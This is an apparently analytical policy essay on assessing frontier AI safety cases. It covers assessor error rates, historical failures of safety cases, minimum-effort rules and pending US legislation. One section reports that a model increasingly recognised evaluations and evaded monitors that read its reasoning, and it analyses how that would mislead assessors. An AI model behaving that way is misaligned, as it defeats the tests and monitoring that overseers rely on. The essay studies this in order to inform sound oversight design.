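A second opinion helps if the two assessors make different mistakes. If both must accept a case and their errors are independent, the pair passes 81% of sound cases and 4% of unsound ones, and the unsound share of accepted cases drops from 25% with one assessor to 7%. Suppose instead that 10% of unsound cases contain a flaw no current test can detect, and each assessor still passes 20% of unsound cases overall. The pair then passes about 11% of unsound cases, and the unsound share of accepted cases falls only to 17%.

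All these rates are assumptions. False acceptances become apparent only if something goes wrong, so an assessor's record of approvals is weak evidence of its accuracy. A regulator could plant cases with deliberate flaws and count how many the assessor accepts. To support a claimed false-acceptance rate of 5%, the assessor would have to catch about 60 planted cases in a row. The few frontier developers would probably file fewer genuine cases than that in a year, and writing convincing fakes would take experts away from assessment.

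### How well people and models judge AI safety today

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine frontier AI safety cases from the viewpoint of safety engineering, the field that developed the method. They complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name without most of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. Published work on AI mostly describes a case that the developer assembles after training to justify releasing the model.

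They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because engineers made choices throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only part of the argument that it is safe. A developer that trains a model, looks for dangerous behaviour and finds none has a much weaker argument, one they say no other safety-critical industry would accept.

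They also find technical faults in the published templates. In one, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. An assessor given such a case would have to supply the missing reasoning, and would then be partly judging their own work.

The critique covers sketches and methods, so it does not show how good a developer's actual safety case would be when a large waiver depended on it. However, it suggests that assessors will have no mature standard to apply.

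A benchmark of safety research proposals provides some evidence on human judgment. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used an AI model to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68%, but only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept the pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that experts agree 77% of the time on these 92 pairs.

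AI models did worse. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60% of pairs. Nearly all the others were close to chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which rank with the best on general tests of AI agents. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little, but none came close to the experts' 77%.

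A finished safety case contains results, which should make it easier to assess than a proposal. But an assessor has to decide whether a system is safe enough, rather than which of two systems is safer, and has to do so from a document whose author stands to gain from approval. The researchers also had much less time than a real assessor, who would have weeks. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

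The models' results matter because an understaffed assessor will be tempted to let AI do the first reading. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound machine-learning research proposals from weak ones, and its results show that the prompt can change the error rates. Under a standard prompt, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B identified every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of the weak ones. Under a harsher prompt, it identified 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the weak ones.

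If a safety assessor had those error rates and 40% of filed cases were sound, 59% of the cases it accepted under the standard prompt would be unsound, compared with 47% under the harsher one. The harsher prompt would cut errors from about 57 to 37 per 100 cases, but about ten of those 37 would be sound cases it rejected. A regulator who looked only at how many more unsound cases were caught would miss those rejections. The error rates come from an old model, and newer models may well do better.

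Models also increasingly recognise tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the system card in which OpenAI reports its tests of its latest models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

This weakens the step from "the model behaved well in our tests" to "the model will behave well in use", on which many safety cases depend, though it does not prove that the model behaves worse when nobody is testing it. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, an unsound case will look sound, while sound cases will look the same as before. If this raised the false-acceptance rate from 20% to 40%, the unsound share of accepted cases would rise from 25% to 40%. Hiring a second assessor to run similar tests would not help much, because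 the same behaviour would mislead both.

This most weakens arguments that a model lacks an ability or is unlikely to attempt harm. A case that relies on outside safeguards, such as a separate program that screens users' requests, depends less on how the model behaves when tested. But if the safeguard is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, evidence of evasion weakens that case too.

### The Nimrod safety case

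On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an independent inquiry commissioned by the defence secretary, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air. The danger had existed for decades because designers had put the pipe too close to places where fuel could collect.

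The aircraft's safety case should have identified this danger. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced it between 2001 and 2005. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved generally assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed the risk of fire from the hot pipe as "tolerable".

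The aircraft nominally had three layers of checking, but everyone assumed it was safe, so their errors were far from independent. This assumption also reversed the burden of proof, because a safety case is supposed to treat a system as unsafe until someone shows otherwise.

The safety case itself did some harm, because it gave the ministry a reason to think that somebody had already searched for such hazards. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The people involved mostly wanted to finish a tedious job, and none of them was trying to escape a burdensome duty. An AI developer with 120 units of compute a year at stake would have a stronger reason to submit a reassuring document.

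### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed local building rules with a national code that specified results. Outer walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Builders could follow an officially accepted design or persuade an approving body that another design would work just as well. The Act also let private certifiers compete with local councils to check plans and inspect buildings.

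During the 1990s, builders put up many houses with smooth plaster-like cladding, small or missing eaves and untreated timber frames. Water got behind the cladding and could not dry out, so the frames rotted. *Weathertightness – Estimating the Cost* (PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2009), a study for the government, estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion to repair.

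The performance standard itself, that walls keep water out, was reasonable. But approving bodies had to predict from drawings and short visits whether an unfamiliar wall would stay dry for years, and many were not equipped to do so. May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, used the case to show that flexible standards need strong accountability, which New Zealand had not provided. Private certifiers depended on builders for business and could lose them to more lenient competitors. The national authority meant to supervise the system did little to find out how well certifiers and councils were doing.

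Competition among certifiers was one of several causes. Councils also approved many leaky houses, and the damage would have been less severe if timber standards had not allowed untreated framing. Because the mistakes took years to appear, every approving body could believe in the meantime that its methods worked.

By the time owners discovered the rot, many of the building companies no longer existed. Private certifiers left the market as insurers withdrew their cover, and councils and homeowners paid much of the cost. Parliament replaced the Act in 2004, abolished the national authority and required the bodies that approve building work to obtain accreditation.

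### What defenders of safety cases reply

Defenders of safety cases generally accept that bad ones exist. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what the developer already believed, and regard them as a misuse of the method. They propose building the case on a continuous process of finding hazards, reducing them and recording the remaining risk. Haddon-Cave took a similar view after the Nimrod accident. He recommended shorter cases that the people operating the aircraft could understand, and wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that British defence authorities later considered risk cases and rejected them.

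Critics within AI safety research make a stronger objection. Feakins and colleagues report Ryan Greenblatt's argument that writing safety cases has bad effects on developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence from the start of development onwards. This defence works for a developer that wants to know the truth, but it is less convincing for one that wants a waiver, because that developer has an incentive to collect evidence that favours acceptance.

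Buhl and colleagues defend safety cases on more practical grounds. Writing out the argument exposes assumptions that a list of test results would hide, such as the belief that a model below a certain score cannot help a terrorist. It also lets outsiders challenge a specific step. Several industries replaced detailed design rules with safety cases because accidents between the 1960s and 1980s had shown that companies could obey the rules without ever thinking comprehensively about safety.

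There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but they would also have considered the Nimrod safety case effective until the aircraft crashed in 2006. Good evidence is hard to get because serious accidents are rare and because companies that write careful cases may also be careful in other ways, so a good safety record may not be due to the case.

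If a convincing case has to show careful decisions throughout development, as the engineers' version of the defence holds, part of the evidence for a good result will be a record of effort, showing who looked for hazards, when they did so and what they changed. The waiver, which excuses developers from effort once they prove a result, would then depend partly on evidence of effort. Developers who received it could also cut the staff who would have produced the evidence for the next case. Whether a government should rely on safety cases before the methods improve is a separate dispute.

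### Who could judge in the United States

No US statute appears to give anyone the job of accepting or rejecting safety cases for frontier AI. The most obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department that already evaluates some models before release under voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress make such evaluations mandatory for the most capable models.

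Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews the proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not stop its release. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the rule would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

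The same default would badly damage a waiver. If the assessor that accepts 90% of sound cases and 20% of unsound ones missed the deadline for one case in five, and those cases succeeded automatically, the unsound share of successful cases would rise from 25% to 37%. An excellent assessor that accepts only 5% of unsound cases but misses as many deadlines would end up at 28% instead of 8%, which is worse than the mediocre assessor that finishes its work. Paying for better judgment achieves little if a legislature does not also pay for enough assessment to meet the deadlines.

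Khan says a draft bill in the House of Representatives implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Running tests costs little compared with training a model, so she expects the main difficulty to be hiring, because AI companies can pay the same people far more. Nearly everyone with the right experience has worked for those companies or could do so later. Conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods before returning to industry would help, but they would also make the job less attractive.

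Anthropic published a rival proposal eight days after OpenAI's. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

OpenAI also wants CAISI to certify private assessors, who would periodically examine matters such as companies' internal use of their models. Khan doubts that enough qualified assessors exist. She also questions why a country with about five frontier developers needs a private market, since governments usually license private assessors when they have too many cases to handle themselves. The number of cases could grow if every new version and internal system needed its own. But a government team might be quicker to set up and would avoid the conflict of interest of a company paying its own assessor.

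If a legislature did choose private assessors, developers could pay into a common fund and the regulator could assign an assessor to each case. The assessor would then have no reason to please the developer, and a developer could not shop around for a lenient one, as New Zealand's builders could. Rotating assessors would also help, although a new team would need time to learn a company's systems.

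Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would have less to learn for each review, and they could watch a model's development instead of depending on a document the company wrote at the end. This is closer to what safety engineers recommend. But people who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its assumptions, as QinetiQ and the ministry shared BAE's, so the evaluators would need regular replacement and a separate office to check their findings.

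Outside testing already works on a small scale. OpenAI gave SecureBio, which studies biological risks, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio found that an early variant, with its separate biological screening switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests that earlier models had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Variants with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, but a safety case that counted the early variant's own refusals as an additional layer of protection would have been wrong.

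SecureBio received the updated configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio therefore had only a week with something close to the final product, and OpenAI had only four days to consider the report. That was enough to find one important flaw in one area of risk. An assessor of a complete safety case would have to cover every area, check the argument connecting them and perhaps ask for new tests.

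The auditors under the White House accord are the assessors closest to starting work. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the voluntary agreement on September 29, 2026, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. The accord adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

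In December the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, each would form an internal safety team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that they "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the deadline for hiring them falls a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check.

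| Possible assessor | Who would pay | What it would examine | If the findings are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, under OpenAI's proposal | Government | The model and its safeguards before release | The developer publishes its response and may still release the model |
| Certified private assessors, under the same proposal | Probably the developer | Internal use, security and monitoring, at intervals | CAISI receives the findings |
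| Embedded evaluators, under the SAFE AI Act draft | Probably the government | Development inside the company | The government could block the model |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | Whether internal controls work | A committee of the company's board reviews the report |

The accord's auditors would also answer a narrower question than an assessor of safety cases would. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without knowing whether those procedures make its models safe enough. The auditor's report could support part of a safety case, such as the claim that staff respond to misuse alerts, but justifying a waiver would also require a judgment about the remaining risk.

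Government supervision of the accord is weak. The task force that oversees it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's chair may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards. The companies could then influence both the choice of auditor and the standard the auditor applies.

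Some auditors want stricter rules for their own profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor makes a similar argument, warning that careless competitors will undercut those who do the work properly. Both work for firms that sell audits to technology companies, so tighter rules could bring them business. But their warning matches what happened in New Zealand, where certifiers competed for business from the builders they were supposed to check.

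## An outcome requirement with a minimum level of effort behind it

Because assessors will accept some unsafe systems, a legislature that requires a safety result may also want to guarantee some effort. It could use either of two rules, which push developers in opposite directions. A substitute fallback lets developers do the minimum work instead of achieving the result, while a standing minimum requires both.

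In the running example, a developer with 1,000 units of compute would voluntarily devote 80 to safety. Suppose that reaching the required result takes 350 units and the law sets the minimum effort at 200. With a substitute fallback, the developer can comply either by adding 270 units and reaching the result or by adding 120 and missing it. A developer that cares only about conserving compute will add 120, leaving its safety work 150 units short of what the result requires. With a standing minimum, a developer that stops at 200 units is still in breach, so it has to use 350 or withhold the system.

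Let *R* be the effort that the result requires, *M* the minimum and *v* the effort the developer would make voluntarily. A developer that does no more than it must will spend:

- max(*v*, *R*) under an outcome requirement alone
- max(*v*, min(*R*, *M*)) with a substitute fallback
- max(*v*, *R*, *M*) with a standing minimum

| Effort needed for the result | Outcome requirement alone | With a fallback of 200 | With a standing minimum of 200 |
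|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| 150 | 150 | 150 | 200 |
| 350 | 350 | 200 | 350 |
| 600 | 600 | 200 | 600 |

The fallback never requires a developer to do more than the outcome requirement would on its own, and it gives the most relief to developers whose systems are hardest to make safe. The standing minimum never reduces the effort required, and it adds work only when the outcome takes little effort to achieve. That extra work is useful if the assessor makes a mistake, but otherwise looks wasteful.

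An accepted safety case may be unsound, as 12 of the 48 were in the earlier example. If acceptance ended all duties, those 12 developers could drop back to 80 units each. A standing minimum would keep them at 200, but it would also keep the 36 developers with sound cases at that level, as refusing a waiver would.

### Ways to misuse a fallback

Under a fallback, the developer that needs 350 units gains nothing from stopping at 300. It also has no reason to use its 200 units well, since it has already given up on the result.

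US transport rules long contained a fallback that tried to deal with this. A contractor bidding for federally funded work had to meet a goal for subcontracting to disadvantaged businesses or document good-faith efforts to do so. Officials were supposed to judge whether those efforts could reasonably have succeeded. An AI regulator could judge a developer's safety work in the same way, but it would need much of the expertise required to judge the result.

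A fallback is easier to defend when nobody can measure the result. If no test exists for some danger, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban, so a government that doesn't want a ban has to require something else. However, developers influence what assessors can measure. A company could choose a model design that is hard to inspect, or neglect to develop the relevant tests, and then claim the fallback. The assessor should therefore decide whether a result is measurable, and the decision should expire after a few months.

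Setting the fallback higher than the usual cost of compliance also helps. At 400 units instead of 200, the developer that needs 350 would reach the result, and only the one that needs 600 would use the fallback. But the regulator would have to know roughly what compliance costs, and developers have an incentive to exaggerate it.

### When a limit on cost makes sense

Economists have a good argument for giving companies a way out of an expensive target. In *Effluent Charges and Licenses Under Uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) considered a regulator that does not know what it will cost firms to clean up their pollution. The regulator issues a fixed number of tradable pollution licences, charges a penalty for each unit a firm emits beyond its licences, and pays a smaller subsidy for each licence a firm leaves unused.

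The price of a licence then stays between the subsidy and the penalty, because no firm would pay more for a licence than the penalty it avoids, or sell one for less than the subsidy. If cleaning up turns out to be very expensive, firms pay the penalty on some of their pollution and pollute more than the licences allow. If it turns out to be cheap, they collect the subsidy and pollute less than the licences allow.

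Roberts and Spence showed that this mixture can achieve a lower expected total of pollution damage and clean-up cost than either a charge or licences alone. Each extra unit of pollution usually does more damage than the one before. A single charge sets the same price for every unit, as if all were equally harmful, and a fixed number of licences rules out even the first unit over the limit. A low price up to the limit and a higher one beyond it match the actual damage more closely.

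A substitute fallback also limits the burden of compliance, but it lacks the charge on each unit. Suppose the gap between 80 and 350 units of effort consists of ten equal steps of risk reduction. The first step takes 9 units of compute and each further step takes 4 more than the one before, so the last takes 45. If the regulator charges 30 units for every step left undone, the developer completes the six steps that take less than 30. It spends 114 units on them and is charged 120 for the other four. At a charge of 50, it would complete all ten.

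Under the fallback, the same developer must do 120 extra units of safety work however many steps it completes. That would be enough for the six steps that take the least work, but the developer would meet the requirement just as well by running useless experiments. A regulator that charges by the step has to know how far a developer missed the target. Meters can measure this for sulphur or sewage, but assessors of frontier AI struggle even to determine whether a system passes.

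A ceiling is most useful when compliance costs are very uncertain and a small miss does only a little more harm. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) bases this reasoning on the relative slopes of the marginal cost and marginal benefit curves. If harm rises steeply beyond some point, a firm limit is better, because getting the quantity wrong does more damage than getting the price wrong.

Catastrophic AI risk does not fit neatly into this comparison. Expected harm is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its size, so each extra 1-in-10,000 chance adds the same amount. That seems to favour a charge, but the charge would have to be enormous. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, each extra 1-in-10,000 chance per year adds $100 million a year in expected harm, and no sum of money could compensate for human extinction. A fallback of 200 units is unrelated to any such figure.

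Pollution regulators also need a ceiling because they often cannot let a plant close, for example when it treats a town's sewage. An AI developer that cannot make a new model safe enough can keep selling the old one, so the cost of an outcome requirement is already limited to what the company loses by waiting. The case for a ceiling would be stronger for systems that hospitals or power grids already depended on, because withdrawing them suddenly could itself do harm.

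### American water law after 1972

One well-documented standing minimum was adopted because a rule based on results alone had failed. Under the Water Quality Act of 1965, American states set standards for the condition of their interstate rivers and lakes. To act against a factory, officials had to link its discharge to the condition of the water, which was difficult where many plants shared a river. A Senate committee found in 1971 that the federal enforcement procedure, created in 1948, had led to only one court case. The Supreme Court wrote in *EPA v. California* (1976) that the standards had focused on "the tolerable effects rather than the preventable causes" of pollution.

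In 1972, Congress required industrial plants to meet limits based on the "best practicable" technology by July 1977 and on the "best available" technology by July 1983. Cities had to install secondary treatment by July 1977. These requirements applied even where a river was already clean, apart from exceptions such as the section 301(h) waivers. Congress also kept the water-quality standards. Where the required technology would still leave a river too dirty, the plant's permit had to impose stricter limits.

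In *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, Keiser and Shapiro (2019) found that the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. They attributed part of the improvement to federal grants for sewage plants, which cost about $650 billion. Making one mile of river fishable through these grants cost around $1.5 million a year, and nearby house prices rose by less than the grants cost. House prices miss some benefits, but the study gives little support to the idea that a uniform minimum is cheap.

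EPA also put the technology limits first, because it could check them plant by plant. The Act required states to calculate how much pollution each dirty river could take and divide that amount among the sources, but most states did little of this until environmental groups sued in the 1980s and 1990s. The 2025 Supreme Court ruling on San Francisco's permit further weakened the water-quality requirements. If an AI rule demanded both compute and a safety result, regulators would probably also enforce the compute requirement, because it is easier to measure, and neglect the safety result, even though it matters more.

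### The floor under banks' own risk models

Banking offers a closer comparison, because regulators let large banks estimate their own risk. A bank must hold capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses, in proportion to its assets weighted by risk. Under Basel II, a 2004 agreement among central banks and supervisors, a bank could calculate many of these weights with its own models if its supervisor approved them. A bank that estimates a lower risk can hold less capital, much as a developer whose safety case is accepted could do less safety work.

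*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) tested what happened using records of individual German loans. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages after 2007, so the paper could compare loans under a bank's own model with loans under the standard weights, including loans to the same company. An earlier version reported that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the models defaulted more often than loans under the standard weights but carried lower risk weights.

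The banks charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave supervisors. Banks that stood to gain more from underreporting also did more of it. This evidence is better than anything available on AI safety cases. Defaults are common enough to count and supervisors had approved the models, whereas an AI assessor would be checking forecasts of events that have never happened.

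The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision responded in December 2017 with an *output floor*. A bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give:

risk-weighted assets = max(own models, 72.5% × standard weights).

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are $100 billion under the standard weights and $50 billion under its own models. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it would need $8 billion of capital under the standard weights and $4 billion under its models. The full floor raises the $4 billion to $5.8 billion. A favourable model can still reduce the bank's requirement, but to no more than 27.5% below the standard one.

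This is a standing minimum, but it limits how far one estimate of risk can fall below another and does not require effort. The Basel rules also include a leverage ratio, which is more like a fixed compute share. It requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, however risky they are.

Governments have been slow to apply the full output floor. The committee's own schedule, which it delayed by a year during the pandemic, has the floor at 65% in 2026 and 72.5% from 2028. Practice differs widely:

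- Australia has applied the full 72.5% since January 2023.
- The European Union's schedule sets 55% for 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions lasting until 2032.
- Canada reached 67.5%, then postponed further increases indefinitely in February 2025.
- Britain planned to start in January 2027.
- US regulators proposed a version in 2023 and did not adopt it.

Each government worries about putting a heavier burden on its own banks than their foreign competitors bear, and governments with large AI companies would have the same worry about a compute floor.

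Once the floor binds, however, a bank that replaces risky loans with safer ones may see no change in its requirement, because the standard weights are too coarse to reflect the difference. Banks with many low-risk mortgages have complained about this for years. Under a standing minimum for AI, a developer that found a cheaper way to make its systems safe would likewise get no credit for it, unless the legislature set the minimum low enough to catch only the most implausible claims.

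### Proposals that shift resources or impose a wait

Most AI proposals in 2026 combine a safety test with limits on capabilities work, and few require a minimum amount of safety work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, developed its version after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP considers the word "pacing" vague and proposes an if-then rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to other work.

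The resources could go to research that makes further automation safer, by improving models or strengthening society's defences. They could also go to serving customers and building applications. In the running example, a company told to move 100 units out of risky research could sell all 100 to customers and leave its safety work at 80. IFP's proposal therefore restricts an input without setting a minimum level of effort, and it leaves open whether the government should influence where the resources go. IFP accepts that paced automated research might still improve AI much faster than it improves today.

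In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that safety spending is not enough on its own and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. If some safety research has to happen in sequence, doubling the compute will not halve the time it takes.

Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit evaluators who work inside the company. The law would keep companies from moving too quickly to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better ones without human involvement, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. None of the five principles requires developers to devote a minimum share of their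 effort to safety.

Lifland (2026) quotes the central provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend that period substantially.

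Unlike the blocking power, which depends on a judgment about risk, the wait applies to every significantly more capable model, even one that looks safe. It is therefore a standing minimum, measured in days. It is easier to check than a compute floor because officials can count days without deciding what qualifies as safety research. But a company can spend those days doing nothing useful. A developer that devotes 80 units a year to safety would do about 13 units of safety work in 60 days. If a floor also required 200 units a year, it would do about 33.

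Lifland supports the wait but expects it to have only a modest effect. The estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which Gould and Bostock also used for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
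|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Anthropic has committed to try the 14-day version. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They contrast this with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain in his September essay. Lifland also estimates that postponing a single large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

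The two analyses rely on the same model, so their agreement means little. Lifland also calls it generous to assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delay would be shorter if a company could treat most updates as too minor to count. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the number of days.

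Lifland thinks governments should have the blocking power but doubts that a well-defined procedure would prevent arbitrary decisions, as Amodei hopes. Given the current state of risk assessment, Lifland expects judgments to be contested under any procedure.

Principles are also easier to support than specific legal language. Quartz reported in June that Anthropic wanted independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models, with penalties tied to global revenue. By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder.

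### Bills in Congress and California

Members of Congress have made three main proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This combines an outcome requirement with a licence. Hashim and colleagues don't mention the Act setting a minimum level of effort or a limit on inputs.

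Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations. The earlier July version required developers to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and they could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that did not affect how a company had to divide its compute.

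The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to combining an outcome test with minimum-effort rules. It would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

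CAISI might never use this power. The bounds on inputs would also be upper limits, so they would not require a developer to do more safety work. Human oversight is closer to a minimum level of effort, because a company would have to assign people to it regardless of its test results.

The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to have fully automated AI research by 2028, so the limits might take effect after the development they are meant to control. The sponsors are still changing the text. When they published an outline in November, Beyer said they were seeking input from experts, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan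 AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

A California bill would go further on effort. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. According to *RTFB*, a review of the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would set minimum spending on safety and security, limit the share of compute for AI research and make companies wait before using new models in that research. The spending requirement would be a standing minimum level of effort, since it would apply alongside the other limits.

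Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the state's Office of Emergency Services would review the compute cap and the delay every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies. A companion bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB-53 with embedded evaluators and better enforcement. If both passed, California would have both outside evaluation and required spending. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but admits that a year earlier he was too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation to support such a bill.

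| Proposal | Safety result | Effort or input rule |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's if-then rule | Thresholds for dangerous automated research | Incentives to move resources, possibly to customers |
| Amodei's principles | Government can block unacceptable risks | Wait of 60 to 90 days |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Government can block dangerous models | None reported |
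| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government standards, with a power to block | CAISI may limit inputs and require human oversight |
| California's SB 27 | Possible limits on capability growth | Minimum safety spending, a compute cap and a delay |

### Why conditional rules need compute accounts

A conditional rule needs a consequence for developers that fail the condition. Lifland argues that this consequence nearly always involves restricting an input to AI development. For example, if a company's safeguards are inadequate, the government might forbid training runs above a certain size until the safeguards improve. An inspector would then have to verify that none of the company's data centres is secretly carrying out such a run.

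Suppose an assessor rejects a safety case and bans the model from internal research. The developer reports 900 units of compute, and an auditor confirms that none of them runs the model. If the developer has another 100 units that the auditor doesn't know about, it can run the model there. Auditors therefore need to check both that the reported compute is used as the developer says and that there is no unreported compute. The same problem affects some direct safety requirements, because a developer could leave its monitoring on where auditors look and off elsewhere.

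A waiting period is particularly hard to check. The model may already be on sale, so auditors have to separate customers' work from the company's own. They also have to make sure the company does not do its research through an ordinary customer account or with a rival's model.

Lifland gives another reason to watch research as well as large training runs. If a government delays only the training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods and storing them up. Rivals could steal those methods before they are used, and capabilities could jump once the government approves a run.

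The argument applies less to rules about selling models. A government can see whether a banned model is on the market, and it can fine a company without knowing how many chips the company has. Lifland also accepts that shutting down all the chips would not require accounts of how companies divide them between uses. But internal use of models worries regulators more as AI does more of the research, and nobody outside a company can see that use without such accounts.

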